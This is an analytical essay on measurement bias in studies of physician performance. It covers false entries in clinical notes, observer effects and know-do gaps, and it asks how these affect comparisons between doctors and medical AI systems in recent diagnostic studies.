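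Researchers can't treat physicians' notes as a cautious minimum of what happened in a visit, because notes sometimes include things that didn't happen. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared 105 notes by 36 Veterans Affairs physicians with secret recordings of the same visits, made by actors posing as patients. The notes omitted 455 findings and included 181 that had not taken place. Nine in ten notes contained at least one error.

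On balance, these notes understated the care by 274 findings, or about 2.6 per visit. But an auditor who corrected for the average omission would still credit some doctors with examinations they never did. The errors also affected billing, because US insurers pay more for visits with more extensive documentation. Twenty-one of the notes justified a higher charge than the recording did, and four justified a lower one.

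Doctors write such entries even with an observer beside them. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), trained observers followed emergency medicine residents, qualified doctors in specialist training, for four to eight hours at a time. The residents thought they were in a time-and-motion study of how they took histories and examined patients. They did not know that the researchers would check their notes against what the observers saw and recorded.

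Across 180 consultations with nine residents, the observers' evidence confirmed 53% of the checkable entries for physical examination and 38.5% of those for the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in each part of the body. The typical note listed 14 body systems in this review, while the typical conversation covered five. Many residents used a stock phrase saying all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Excluding that phrase raises the confirmed share for the review of systems to 54%.

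Most of the false entries were about parts of the body that had little to do with the complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital problems, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ear, nose or throat. An auditor interested in the main complaint would therefore be misled less often than the overall figures suggest. However, three of the original 12 residents withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose, and their notes may have been worse than the others'.

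The residents had reason to examine patients carefully while someone watched, but not to take special care over their notes. This fits the earlier evidence that people under observation improve what they believe the observer is judging. The confirmed share might be lower on an ordinary shift if the observer prompted some examinations that the residents would otherwise have skipped but still recorded.

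False entries also weaken studies that use notes to look for a Hawthorne effect, such as the comparison of family doctors' records in Ohio. Doctors who record a full examination whether or not they did one will appear to behave the same with and without an observer.

In New Jersey, feedback only slightly reduced what Schwartz and colleagues call fictitious documentation, from 18% to 16%. They counted an entry as fictitious if it appeared in the notes but not in the audio recording, so some of these may have been examinations that a doctor carried out in silence. Notes also do not reliably show what the patient came to discuss. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, which covered 49 recorded Veterans Affairs visits, 31 notes accurately reflected the issues patients had raised and 21 accurately reflected those clinicians had raised.

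### What awareness can explain in each comparison

| Study | Instruments compared | What the clinicians knew | Difference found | Could awareness alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethans and colleagues (1991) | Acted test and incognito visits, same 34 doctors | Knew about the test, detected no visits | Test 17 points higher on obligatory actions | Possibly, but the test also removed time pressure |
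| Rethans and van Boven | Written test and incognito visits, same 48 doctors | Knew about the written test | Similar overall, visits better in detail | No, the doctors did no better when aware |
| *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* | Vignettes and incognito visits, same 20 doctors | Had consented to the study, knew about the vignettes | Vignettes 5 points lower | No, the difference runs the other way |
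| Peabody and colleagues | Vignettes and incognito visits, 116 doctors | Knew about the vignettes and that actors might come within a year | Vignettes 5 points lower | No, the difference runs the other way |
| *Measuring compliance with preventive care guidelines* | Notes and actors' checklists, same visits | Same knowledge for both measures | Notes 16% lower | No, doctors left care out of the notes |
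| Schwartz and colleagues (2011) | Announced visits to students, unannounced visits to internists | Only the students knew which patients were actors | Internists had 0.43 times the odds of planning appropriate care | No one can tell, because training and setting differ too |
| Schwartz and colleagues (2020) | Incognito visits before and after feedback | Expected four visits throughout | 10 points higher after feedback | Unlikely, since they expected visits in both periods |
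| Weiner and colleagues | Notes and hidden recordings, same visits | Did not know which patients were recording them | 181 false entries and 455 omissions in 105 notes | No, both sources describe the same visit |
| Berdahl and colleagues | Notes and open observation, same consultations | Knew about the observer but not the check on their notes | 53% of checkable examination entries confirmed | No, both sources describe the same consultation |

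## Separating observation from other causes of the gap

A doctor can score higher in a test than in the clinic for reasons unrelated to being watched. The test may allow more time, supply every laboratory result on request or attract only the most motivated doctors. To find out how much of the gap comes from observation, a researcher has to change one condition at a time.

### Dividing a 20-point gap

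Suppose doctors who volunteer for a vignette test complete 75% of a checklist, while doctors in the same district complete 55% with real patients when nobody is watching. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) With unlimited money, a research team could get from the first score to the second in six steps.

| Change made | Score afterwards | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None: volunteers answer vignettes with no time limit | 75% | |
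| Every doctor takes the test | 73% | 2 |
| The test allows only as much time as the clinic does | 68% | 5 |
| Doctors can use only the tests and drugs their clinic stocks | 65% | 3 |
| An announced actor in the doctor's own clinic replaces the vignette | 67% | −2 |
| The actor comes unannounced | 58% | 9 |
| Real patients replace the actor | 55% | 3 |

Observation accounts for nine of the 20 points here. The change of instrument has a negative share because these vignettes understated the doctors' ability, as Peabody's may have.

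Payment has no row of its own because it helps explain why doctors score nine points lower when they think nobody is assessing them. Suppose the same doctors worked in a clinic where patients paid them directly, and scored 62% with an unannounced actor and 67% with an announced one. The gap would be five points instead of nine, so four points would depend on how the doctors are paid.

The shares also depend on the order of the steps. A doctor who asks only a few questions doesn't need much time, so a time limit has little effect. If the team had sent unannounced actors before it limited the time, observation might have accounted for 13 points and time for one. The total would still be 20, but no single figure for the effect of observation holds under all conditions.

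Two of the steps are hard to carry out. Doctors who refuse a test have no score, and most of those invited in the Dutch comparison did not take part. A partial solution is to send unannounced actors posing as patients to every doctor under an ethics waiver, invite all the doctors to the test afterwards, and compare the visits of those who accept and those who refuse.

The last step is difficult because a real patient's illness is uncertain. Researchers can get closer to it by varying how the actors behave. In *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, Kovacs, Lagarde and Cairns had incognito actors in Senegal randomly vary how much information they disclosed, which isolates one way patients affect their own care.

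### When two doctors get the same test score

Most studies have only a test score and a practice score. *Money for Nothing* (Das and Hammer, 2005) tested doctors in Delhi with vignettes and observed them at work a month later. The doctors did less than they knew they should, and those who knew more did more. Private doctors, whose patients paid for each service, came closer to doing what they knew they should than public doctors on fixed salaries. Under-qualified private doctors knew less than better-qualified public doctors but gave better care on average.

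Leonard, Masatu and Vialou (2007), in *Getting Doctors to Do Their Best*, found a similar pattern in the Arusha region. Years of training explained the differences in what doctors knew. The type of organisation they worked for best explained what they did with patients and the gap between their knowledge and their practice.

These conclusions depend on two assumptions. Suppose doctors A and B both score 70% on the vignettes, but A completes 60% of the checklist in the clinic and B completes 45%. To conclude that B makes less effort, we must assume that equal vignette scores mean equal ability with real patients, which would be false if B had memorised the guidelines but was poor at getting a frightened patient to talk. We must also assume that the 15-point difference in the clinic is not merely due to differences between their patients. If half of B's patients have come to renew a prescription,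 many of the questions on the checklist are unnecessary for them.

If the doctors in Delhi worked harder while the observer watched, the true gap was larger than the measured one. If public doctors reacted more strongly than private ones, as they did in Arusha, the study also understated the difference between the two sectors.

Using an actor who poses as a patient removes the need for the second assumption, because every doctor sees the same patient. Das and Mohpal (2016), in *The “Know-Do” gap in primary medical care*, sent actors to health care providers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and later gave the same providers vignettes of the same conditions. The study produced 366 pairs of results for doctors with an MBBS, the standard Indian medical degree.

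| Treatment in the vignette | Right with the actor | Too much with the actor | Wrong with the actor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 25 | 46 | 44 | 115 |
| Too much | 42 | 114 | 81 | 237 |
| Wrong | 1 | 8 | 5 | 14 |

In 171 of the pairs (47%), the actor got worse treatment than the doctor later proposed in the vignette. Doctors proposed the wrong treatment in 4% of the vignettes but gave it in 36% of the actors' visits, so the know-do gap was wide.

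But the results cast some doubt on the assumption that vignette scores measure ability with patients. Doctors who chose the right treatment in the vignette gave it to the actor 22% of the time, compared with 18% for doctors who proposed too much treatment in the vignette.

In another 51 pairs (14%), doctors did better with the actor than in the vignette. Some probably made a lucky choice in the clinic. Others may have added unnecessary drugs to their vignette answers to seem thorough, much as the Dutch doctors took more superfluous actions when they knew about the test. If luck and unnecessary additions can produce these 51 pairs, some of the 171 pairs in which doctors did better in the vignette are probably noise too.

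### The same doctor in two clinics

A well-run organisation may get its doctors to work harder, or it may hire doctors who work hard anyway. *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2016) separated these explanations by comparing the same doctors in two jobs. Most government doctors in Madhya Pradesh also had a private practice, although this was illegal at the time. They earned a fixed salary from the government and fees from their private patients.

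The team sent unannounced actors to the doctors' public and private clinics. The actors presented with asthma or unstable angina, or described a child at home with dysentery. Sixty-nine doctors saw actors in both places. In their public clinics, the doctors spent about a minute and a half with each actor and completed 18% of the checklist. In their private clinics, they spent twice as long and completed 50% more items. Their diagnoses were no more accurate in private, but they gave a correct treatment in about 52% of visits, compared with 38% in public. They also prescribed antibiotics, which neither asthma nor angina called for, less often in private (36% against 48%).

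Observation can't explain these differences, because the doctors did not know about the actors in either clinic. Differences in skill can't explain them either. The results held when Das and colleagues adjusted for possible advantages of the private clinics, such as better equipment or shorter queues. Doctors might also have expected a different kind of patient in each place, although interviews with real patients showed that the two groups overlapped a great deal.

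More troublingly, doctors may have neglected public patients to push them towards the paid clinic. Doctors with a private practice were no more likely to refer an actor elsewhere than doctors without one, which is evidence against this but does not rule it out. Even if they did not, the comparison measures more than the effect of the fee, because private doctors also have to persuade patients to come back.

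The team also observed more than 1,000 consultations with real patients. Doctors again made more effort in private practice, so the pattern was not limited to the three scripted cases. The observer's presence may have changed the size of the difference but did not remove it.

These findings don't show that fees improve care everywhere. Private providers charged more when they dispensed more medicines, so fees can reward unnecessary drugs as well as effort. Das and colleagues argue that the extra effort matters more where salaried doctors do very little, and the extra drugs matter more where doctors already work hard. Patients' demands don't fully explain overtreatment. Lagarde and Blaauw (2022) report that recent studies with incognito patients found high rates of overtreatment even when the patient had asked for nothing, often by providers who knew the appropriate treatment.

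### Busy times in Senegal

Doctors often blame poor care on a lack of time. Comparing busy clinics with quiet ones is a bad way to test this, because good doctors attract more patients. The ideal study would randomly assign doctors to longer or shorter queues. Kovacs and Lagarde (2022), in *Does high workload reduce the quality of healthcare?*, came close in rural Senegal. They sent actors on a schedule fixed in advance for logistical reasons, so whether an actor arrived at a busy time was largely chance.

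The actors presented five cases and made 881 visits to 198 public facilities. The analysis excludes 64 visits in which clinicians later identified the actor correctly. A visit counted as busy if more people were waiting for the clinician than he or she usually saw in a whole day. This was true of 23% of visits, with an average of 9.8 patients waiting, compared with 3.5 at other times. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

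| Outcome | Overall average | Difference at busy times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist score | 31% | −0.1 points | −4.0 to 3.8 |
| Length of consultation | 12.6 minutes | −1.5 minutes | −3.3 to 0.2 |
| Correct management | 35% | −10.7 points | −25.0 to 3.6 |

The checklist result is convincing. Clinicians left out more than two thirds of the recommended questions and examinations whether or not people were queuing. Kovacs and Lagarde also describe the effect on correct management as close to zero, but their table shows an estimated drop of almost 11 percentage points from an average of 35%, and the data are compatible with either a much larger drop or a small rise. Their other measure, the number of people waiting, does give an effect near zero (0.1 points per patient). The study therefore does not rule out that busy clinicians make more mistakes even though they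 ask as many questions.

These clinicians had time to spare, because they saw five to nine patients a day at 13 minutes each, or at most two hours of consultations. Even so, 44% of those surveyed were unhappy with their workload. The finding is weak evidence about a doctor with 30 appointments, who must shorten one conversation to lengthen another.

Kovacs and Lagarde mention an earlier study in Tanzania that also found no harm from higher workloads, but it relied on researchers sitting in the room. Their presence could have kept clinicians working hard on busy days and hidden the effect of workload. Observation can therefore distort a comparison between busy and quiet days as well as a measure of average performance.

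### What the clinic has, and what the actor can show

A vignette can give a doctor the result of any test, but a rural clinic may lack the equipment to run it. Researchers can measure how much a lack of supplies contributes to the gap by equipping some clinics at random, or they can remove its effect by using a scoring rule that doesn't penalize clinicians for it. In Senegal, for example, clinicians assessed on angina earned credit for either recording an electrocardiogram or referring the patient to a larger facility, so those without the machine could still get full marks.

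The effect of the instrument is harder to separate out. In the Sichuan study by Meng and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed angina about equally well in the vignette and the visit, but not diabetes. In the vignette, 48% of clinicians at township health centres and 28% at village clinics diagnosed diabetes, compared with 2% and 7% when incognito actors presented the case.

Some of that drop may come from using actors as patients. They had learned to avoid invasive procedures, which probably ruled out a blood test, and a healthy person's blood sugar would have looked normal anyway. A clinician who asked for the right test in the vignette could have received a result that confirmed diabetes, but in the visit may have had only the patient's thirst as evidence.

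*Using standardized patients to assess the quality of type 2 diabetes care*, another study with incognito actors in rural western China, shows how much such details might matter. Village clinicians diagnosed diabetes in 70% of visits, and those at township centres and county hospitals did so in almost all of theirs. Variation in skill is unlikely to explain a difference between 2% and nearly 100%. The scripts probably gave clinicians different amounts of information, or the researchers had different standards for a correct answer. To isolate the effect of the instrument, a study would have to give the same clinicians a vignette and an announced actor with the same case, in random order, with the same test results available in both.

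### Does a higher checklist score mean better care?

Most of these gaps are differences in checklist scores. A serious objection to using them is that a doctor who does less in the clinic than in a test may be practising better medicine. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness after three questions and skip the other ten. Extra diagnostic tests can also do harm, since a false alarm may lead to treatment the patient never needed.

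Expert shortcuts do not explain the low scores in most of these studies, because the doctors who asked few questions were not usually right. In the 2015 study by Sylvia and colleagues, incognito actors presented symptoms of dysentery or angina to village doctors in Shaanxi, China. Meng and colleagues report that the doctors omitted the recommended questions 82% of the time and made a correct diagnosis 26% of the time. In Senegal, clinicians managed 35% of cases correctly.

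The objection is still partly right, and the model that Das and colleagues use for their Indian results helps explain why. A doctor hears the opening complaint, forms a first guess and then asks questions to improve it. The precision of the doctor's belief after the consultation is:

precision = α + e × K

Here α is the precision of the first guess, e is effort and K is medical knowledge. A doctor with a less precise belief needs to prescribe a wider range of drugs to have a good chance of including the right one. Poor questioning can therefore cause overtreatment even when the doctor earns nothing from the drugs.

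Because effort and knowledge multiply each other, a doctor who can interpret the answer to a question learns more from asking it. In an invented example with α = 1 for everyone, a doctor with K = 4 reaches a precision of 5 with one unit of effort, while a provider with K = 0.5 needs eight units. The doctor can therefore stop earlier, and a checklist that counts only effort would wrongly rank the provider higher.

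Something like this happened in Madhya Pradesh. Private providers, most of whom had no medical training, completed about 23% of the checklist, compared with 16% for public providers in the same markets, but were not significantly more likely to give a correct treatment. Their additional questions were mostly easy ones, and they completed 11 percentage points more of the items that least distinguished good providers from poor ones but no more of the items that best distinguished them. Qualified government doctors completed only 18% of the checklist in their public clinics but diagnosed 15% of cases correctly, compared with 4% for the typical public provider.

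The checklist was a much better guide to quality of care when knowledge stayed the same. When the government doctors worked in their private clinics, they completed more of both the easy and the discriminating items and gave correct treatment more often. A checklist score is therefore safer for comparing the same doctor under two conditions than for comparing doctors with different training. Researchers can make the score fairer by limiting the checklist to essential items or, as Das and colleagues also did, by giving more weight to items that separate good providers from poor ones.

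In the Chinese diabetes study, clinicians completed less than a third of the recommended questions and examinations, and most still made the right diagnosis. But those who completed more were also more likely to diagnose and treat the patient correctly. The overall rate of correct treatment was below 30%, so a good diagnosis score doesn't show that clinicians treated patients correctly.

A checklist of recommended actions doesn't record harmful ones, so harm should be counted separately. In Senegal, clinicians completed 30% of the checklist items for angina, close to the average for all cases, and managed 39% of angina patients correctly, slightly above average. But they gave a harmful treatment in 22% of angina visits, compared with 2% or less for the other cases in which the researchers assessed drugs.

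## Judging the physician arm of an AI study

Doctors in studies that compare them with AI usually know they are being assessed. If that makes them work harder than usual, the study compares the AI with better care than most patients get. Researchers at Google DeepMind and two academic hospitals raised this possibility in May 2026, after three physicians outscored their AI in simulated video consultations.

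### Three physicians on a video call

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested AI co-clinician, a system that talks to patients over live video and can guide them through a simple physical examination. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scripted scenarios, including a shoulder injury that the patient describes as back pain. Of their 120 calls, 30 went to AI co-clinician, 60 to two other AI systems and 30 to three board-certified internists. The internists did not know the diagnoses in advance, but they knew that the researchers were comparing them with AI.

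The residents scored each call as soon as it ended. In the table, a differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and red flags are signs of something dangerous.

| Measure | Physicians | AI co-clinician | Physicians' lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 84.17% | 73.33% | 10.8 |
| Management plan | 90.00% | 81.67% | 8.3 |
| Triage | 91.67% | 91.67% | 0 |
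| Red flags | 86.67% | 66.67% | 20.0 |
| Physical examination | 73.19% | 51.47% | 21.7 |
| Past medical history | 92.50% | 39.17% | 53.3 |

Shah and colleagues also compared the two in seven areas of each scenario, which gave 140 comparisons. Physicians did better in 72, equally well in 49 and worse in 19.

The physicians may have benefited from who graded them as well as from being observed. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician and came from the same two hospitals, so some may have been grading their own seniors. That would raise the physicians' scores even if the physicians had worked as usual.

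### The citations behind the caveat

Shah and colleagues caution that their physicians' scores may overstate the quality of routine care because of the Hawthorne effect. They say doctors who know they are being assessed tend to perform "significantly closer to their best possible practice" than they do unobserved. The caution is reasonable, but the four sources they cite give it little support.

They cite McCarney and colleagues for the Hawthorne effect itself, but the subjects of that study were people with dementia, not clinicians. They cite Goodwin and colleagues for the claim about physicians, who concluded that an observer had little effect on most visits to family doctors in Ohio. That study is not evidence of a larger effect, though it could have missed one.

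Shah and colleagues cite the 2007 review of projects that sent incognito patients to doctors and the New Jersey feedback study by Schwartz and colleagues as evidence of gaps in care that do not show when doctors know they are being assessed. The clinicians in the New Jersey study were not also tested openly, so the study can't show that they would have done better if they had known they were being assessed.

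Physicians' scores in an AI study may overstate the quality of their routine care, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that they do. Dutch general practitioners in the 1991 study by Rethans and colleagues did better in a test than with incognito patients, and care in Arusha improved when an observer entered the room. But the American doctors in Peabody's study scored slightly lower on vignettes than in incognito visits.

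### Which way the error runs

Let A be the AI's score, P the physicians' score in the study and R the score that the same physicians would get in routine care. The study measures A − P. Someone who wants to know whether the AI could improve on ordinary care needs A − R:

A − R = (A − P) + (P − R)

The last term is the net bias in the physician arm. It is positive if the study makes physicians look better than they usually are, and negative if it makes them look worse.

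| Result of the study | If physicians score above their routine level | If physicians score below their routine level |
|---|---|---|
| AI ahead | The AI's lead over routine care is larger | The lead is smaller and may not exist |
| AI behind | The AI may match or beat routine care | The AI is even further behind |

The Hawthorne argument belongs in the middle column. If doctors perform better when observed, an AI that beats them in a study would beat their ordinary work by more, and an AI that narrowly loses might still match the care patients normally get. Both conclusions hold only if the effect of observation outweighs everything else about the test. A study can also lower doctors' scores by making them type instead of talk, taking away their reference books, giving them diseases they have never seen or asking for answers that affect nobody. A small group of volunteers can skew the scores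 in either direction, because the doctors who sign up may be unusually good or unusually poor at the task.

Observation may also add nothing, if the doctors have no unused knowledge to draw on. In that case only the downward influences remain.

The equation also assumes that the AI would score A in routine care. The test conditions affect the AI's results even though it has no reputation to protect in front of a colleague. Shah and colleagues point out that their medically trained actors would follow examination instructions very precisely and probably describe symptoms in clinical terms. An ordinary patient might do neither, so the AI's score may be too high as well.

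### Subtracting the Tanzanian jump

The physicians led the AI by 10.8 points in differential diagnosis, close to the 13-point jump in Arusha. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but if observation had added 13 points here too, the physicians' routine score would be 71.2%, about two points below the AI's 73.3%.

That result depends on which estimate of the observation effect the reader uses. The later Arusha estimate by Brock and colleagues was only 3 percent. The effect also fades over successive consultations. Three physicians shared 30 calls, or about ten each. If observation adds 13 points to a physician's first consultation and one point less to each later one, it adds an average of 8.5 points over ten.

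| Assumed effect of observation | Physicians' adjusted score | AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 10.8 points behind |
| 3 percent of the score | 81.6% | 8.3 points behind |
| 13 points, fading over ten calls | 75.7% | 2.3 points behind |
| 13 points throughout | 71.2% | 2.2 points ahead |

None of these rows is a valid correction, because the two numbers measure different things. The Arusha figure is the share of recommended questions and examinations that patients remembered their clinicians completing. The 84.17% comes from residents' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, not from a count of correct diagnoses, and the published values fit a conversion in which 1 counts as 0% and 5 as 100%. On the original scale, the physicians averaged 4.37 and the AI 3.93, a gap of less than half a point.

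Diagnosis may also respond less to effort than checklist items do. In the Sichuan study by Meng and colleagues, clinicians had a know-do gap in prescribing but none in recognising angina.

The doctors differ too. Much of the reaction to observation in Arusha came from public facilities, where unobserved care was poorer. An American academic internist may already do most of what a case requires and have little to add when observed, or may have a large know-do gap that nobody has measured.

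Both numbers in the subtraction, the 10.8-point gap and the Arusha estimate, are subject to chance error. If we treat the two sets of calls as independent, the published intervals imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 24 points for the gap. Even that interval is too narrow for a conclusion about physicians in general, because only three took part. If physicians' true averages vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of three has a standard error of 5.8 points, so another three could easily have scored six points higher or lower. The Arusha estimate is based on 12 doctors and also has a wide margin of error.

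A more defensible approach is to calculate how large the net bias would have to be to change the conclusion. For the AI to match routine care in differential diagnosis, the study would have to have inflated the physicians' rating by 10.8 points more than the AI's, which is possible. For past medical history, the difference would have to be 53.3 points, far more than any average observer effect in the studies here. The Hawthorne effect might therefore explain why the AI fell slightly short in diagnosis, but it does not plausibly explain the AI's failure to ask about earlier illnesses.

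### When doctors have to type

Many early studies of conversational medical AI used text chat, which suits a language model better than a doctor who normally talks to patients. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. In a pilot, physicians and AMIE, a Google research system for medical consultations, each handled 20 scenarios by text, by audio and by video.

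| Score in the pilot | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, overall | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Physicians, history taking | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Physicians, reasoning and diagnosis | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| AMIE, overall | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |

Physicians scored 13 points lower by text than by video, a change as large as the Arusha jump but in the opposite direction. Most of the loss came from typing rather than from not seeing the patient, since audio alone recovered 11 of the 13 points. Typing seems to have hurt their questioning much more than their reasoning. The pilot was small, a language model did the grading, and different physicians handled the three versions of each scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the results mean we can't safely assume that observation inflates physicians' scores in a text-chat study. Nagda and colleagues say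 that such studies may underestimate physicians.

The main study, from August 2026, compared AMIE with physicians in video consultations across 100 new scenarios. Ten physicians did the consultations, and the other 20 in the headline figure of 30 only graded them. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77%. On the case-specific scoring lists, AMIE earned 83% of the points and the physicians 68%.

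The physicians had every reason to know these calls were a test. They had practised in the pilot, the researchers recorded them, and after each call they completed a long questionnaire about their reasoning. It is unclear from the description of the physician arm whether they could use reference tools. Their calls averaged 9.3 minutes, similar to the visits in Ohio, and AMIE's were no longer. Knowing they were being tested and using a familiar medium could both have helped the physicians, which would make AMIE's lead in diagnosis more impressive.

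The physicians also had to keep their cameras off so that they would resemble an AI without a face, which Nagda and colleagues acknowledge may have made it harder to build rapport. The scoring lists included points for noticing visual signs and guiding patients through examinations. Physicians earned 47% of those points, compared with 74% for AMIE. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from in-person care, where they would examine the patient themselves. If so, their lower score does not necessarily mean they gave worse care.

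This part of the score explains some of AMIE's lead, but not most of it. The published example scoring list gives 4 of its 20 points to perception and examination. Applying those weights to the average scores and leaving out that category reduces AMIE's lead from 15 points to about 12. The net bias therefore probably differs between outcomes: it may slightly favour the physicians in diagnosis, but it more likely disadvantages them in examination and rapport.

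Physician scores can also vary a lot between studies. The three physicians in the AI co-clinician study earned 85% of the case-specific points, and the ten in the AMIE study earned 68%. The studies used different cases and graders, so these scores don't show that one group was better. But 85% would have matched AMIE's 83%, and a reader who saw only one study could easily take its physicians as the standard for the whole profession.

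### Rare diseases and missing textbooks

Two versions of a much harder test have compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult to diagnose. The participant asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to name the disease.

In the 2025 version, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85% of 304 cases, while 21 American and British generalists averaged 19.9%. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the doctors could not use search engines, textbooks, AI or colleagues. That is a severe handicap when the disease is rare, because a good generalist would look it up or call a specialist. The handicap was also uneven, because the doctors had to work alone while MAI-DxO, according to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*,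 emulates a panel of physicians working together.

Microsoft's newer study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and this time the generalists had reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that they solved 36% of the very hard journal cases, while MAI-DxO solved 83%. On more typical emergency cases, the generalists solved 47% and MAI-DxO solved 80%.

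The rise from 19.9% to 36% fits the idea that withholding tools had lowered the physicians' scores, though the two studies may also differ in their cases and doctors. MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians fell from 47 points on the journal cases to 33 on the emergency cases, mainly because the physicians did better when the diseases were less exotic.

The doctors knew that they were solving simulated cases, but being observed could do little to help them diagnose diseases that a generalist may never see. Their scores on the journal cases therefore probably understate how well patients fare in a system where generalists can refer them to specialists. This bias should be smaller on the emergency cases, yet it would have to reach 33 points to explain the AI's whole lead there, and a bias that large would need specific evidence.

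### Second opinions on emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), published in *Science* in April 2026, is another comparison. Most of its experiments tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on written cases. The experiment that drew the most attention tested the full o1 model on the cases of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department.

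Two attending internists and the AI each listed up to five possible diagnoses for every patient at three stages, using the information then available. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and in most cases they said they couldn't tell whether the writer was human.

| Lists with an exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
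| Arrival at the emergency department | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First evaluation by a physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinded grading removes one source of error that affected the co-clinician study. But two physicians are a very small sample, however many patients they assess. At the second stage they were nine points apart, and o1 was 11 points ahead of the better one. A third internist might have closed much of that gap or widened it.

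The two internists gave second opinions from text, without seeing or questioning the patients. The main article does not specify which reference tools they could use. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release that described the results as emergency room decisions, because nobody was managing a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often have to decide what to do immediately and where to send the patient, rather than name the exact disease.

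The internists may have read the notes more carefully because they knew they were in a study. They may also have thought less hard than they would have with a sick patient in front of them. Neither effect can be measured from these data. The lack of contact with the patient probably matters more, so the study is more likely to underestimate than overestimate what these doctors can do at the bedside. It is a much fairer comparison of how well the doctors and the AI interpret the same text.

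For the written cases, the paper's "hundreds of physicians" mostly come from earlier studies. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes these physicians' scores as historical controls. In one experiment, the earlier physicians could use internet searches and medical reference services, but not a language model. They scored a median of 34% on five cases about managing patients, and o1-preview scored 89%.

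That 55-point difference may partly reflect how people answer written questions. allenlimd's letter responding to the paper, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. A checklist that awards a point for each appropriate action favours anyone willing to write down every action, which a language model can do effortlessly. A busy doctor may write only the decisions that seem important.

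Another experiment in the paper is consistent with this explanation. Two physicians graded how well each answer documented its reasoning. The AI earned a perfect score in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. Yet the AI did not include significantly more of the diagnoses that are too dangerous to miss. That comparison had only 18 cases per group, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, physicians fell furthest behind on a measure that rewards thorough writing, where we would expect low stakes to lower their scores most.

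### One hundred and one volunteers

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes NOHARM, a test of whether medical advice could harm patients, built from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, and an answer loses credit for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one. An expanded version of the paper includes a randomised study from 2026 in which 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases.

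All the physicians had consented to the study, so they knew that researchers would score their work. Each answered two cases with internet searches and medical references but no AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI, but still scored below leading AI models working alone.

The comparison with AI alone probably understates what the physicians can do. A generalist had found each question hard enough to send to a specialist, and asking a specialist would normally be the right response. The physicians were also volunteers, recruited through social media and hospital mailing lists, and no patient depended on their answers. The researchers excluded one for spending less than a minute on each case, and some of the others made little or no use of the AI they were offered. Those who consulted it exchanged an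 average of 1.8 messages per case.

Physicians may also lose credit for care they would give but don't write down. An automated grader compared each plan with the specialists' list and often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without stating it. Wu and colleagues found that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and suggest that neither physicians nor AI models may have thought it their job to cover all of these. They gave both almost identical instructions to be complete, which makes the comparison fairer. But a doctor who tells every patient when to come back may not think to write it in a plan, just as doctors leave some of what they do out of their notes. Scoring for completeness may therefore favour the AI even when the instructions are the same.

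The comparison between physicians with and without AI is much less vulnerable to these problems. The same people worked under both conditions, in a balanced order, and knew about the study in both. If observation adds five points to every answer and low stakes subtract eight, the difference between the conditions stays the same.

It would change only if one of these influences affected the conditions differently. A doctor who knows that researchers are studying an AI tool may use it more than usual, as clinicians apparently did in the Tanzanian trial of a digital decision aid. If the NOHARM volunteers did the same, the study overstates how much doctors would gain from the tool in an ordinary clinic. It might understate the gain if doctors with real patients took the AI's suggestions more seriously.

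## Comparing AI with routine care

Whether an AI system is good enough depends on what the patient would get without it. It might replace a specialist's second opinion in a hospital or an ordinary appointment in a clinic, while a person with no doctor nearby might otherwise get no care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system would manage 70 of 100 patients with chest pain correctly. Cardiologists giving each case their full attention would manage 85, ordinary clinics would manage 55, and 30 of the 100 patients would find the right care without an appointment. The right care would then reach 15 fewer patients with the AI system than with the cardiologists, 15 more than with the clinics, and 40 more than without an appointment.

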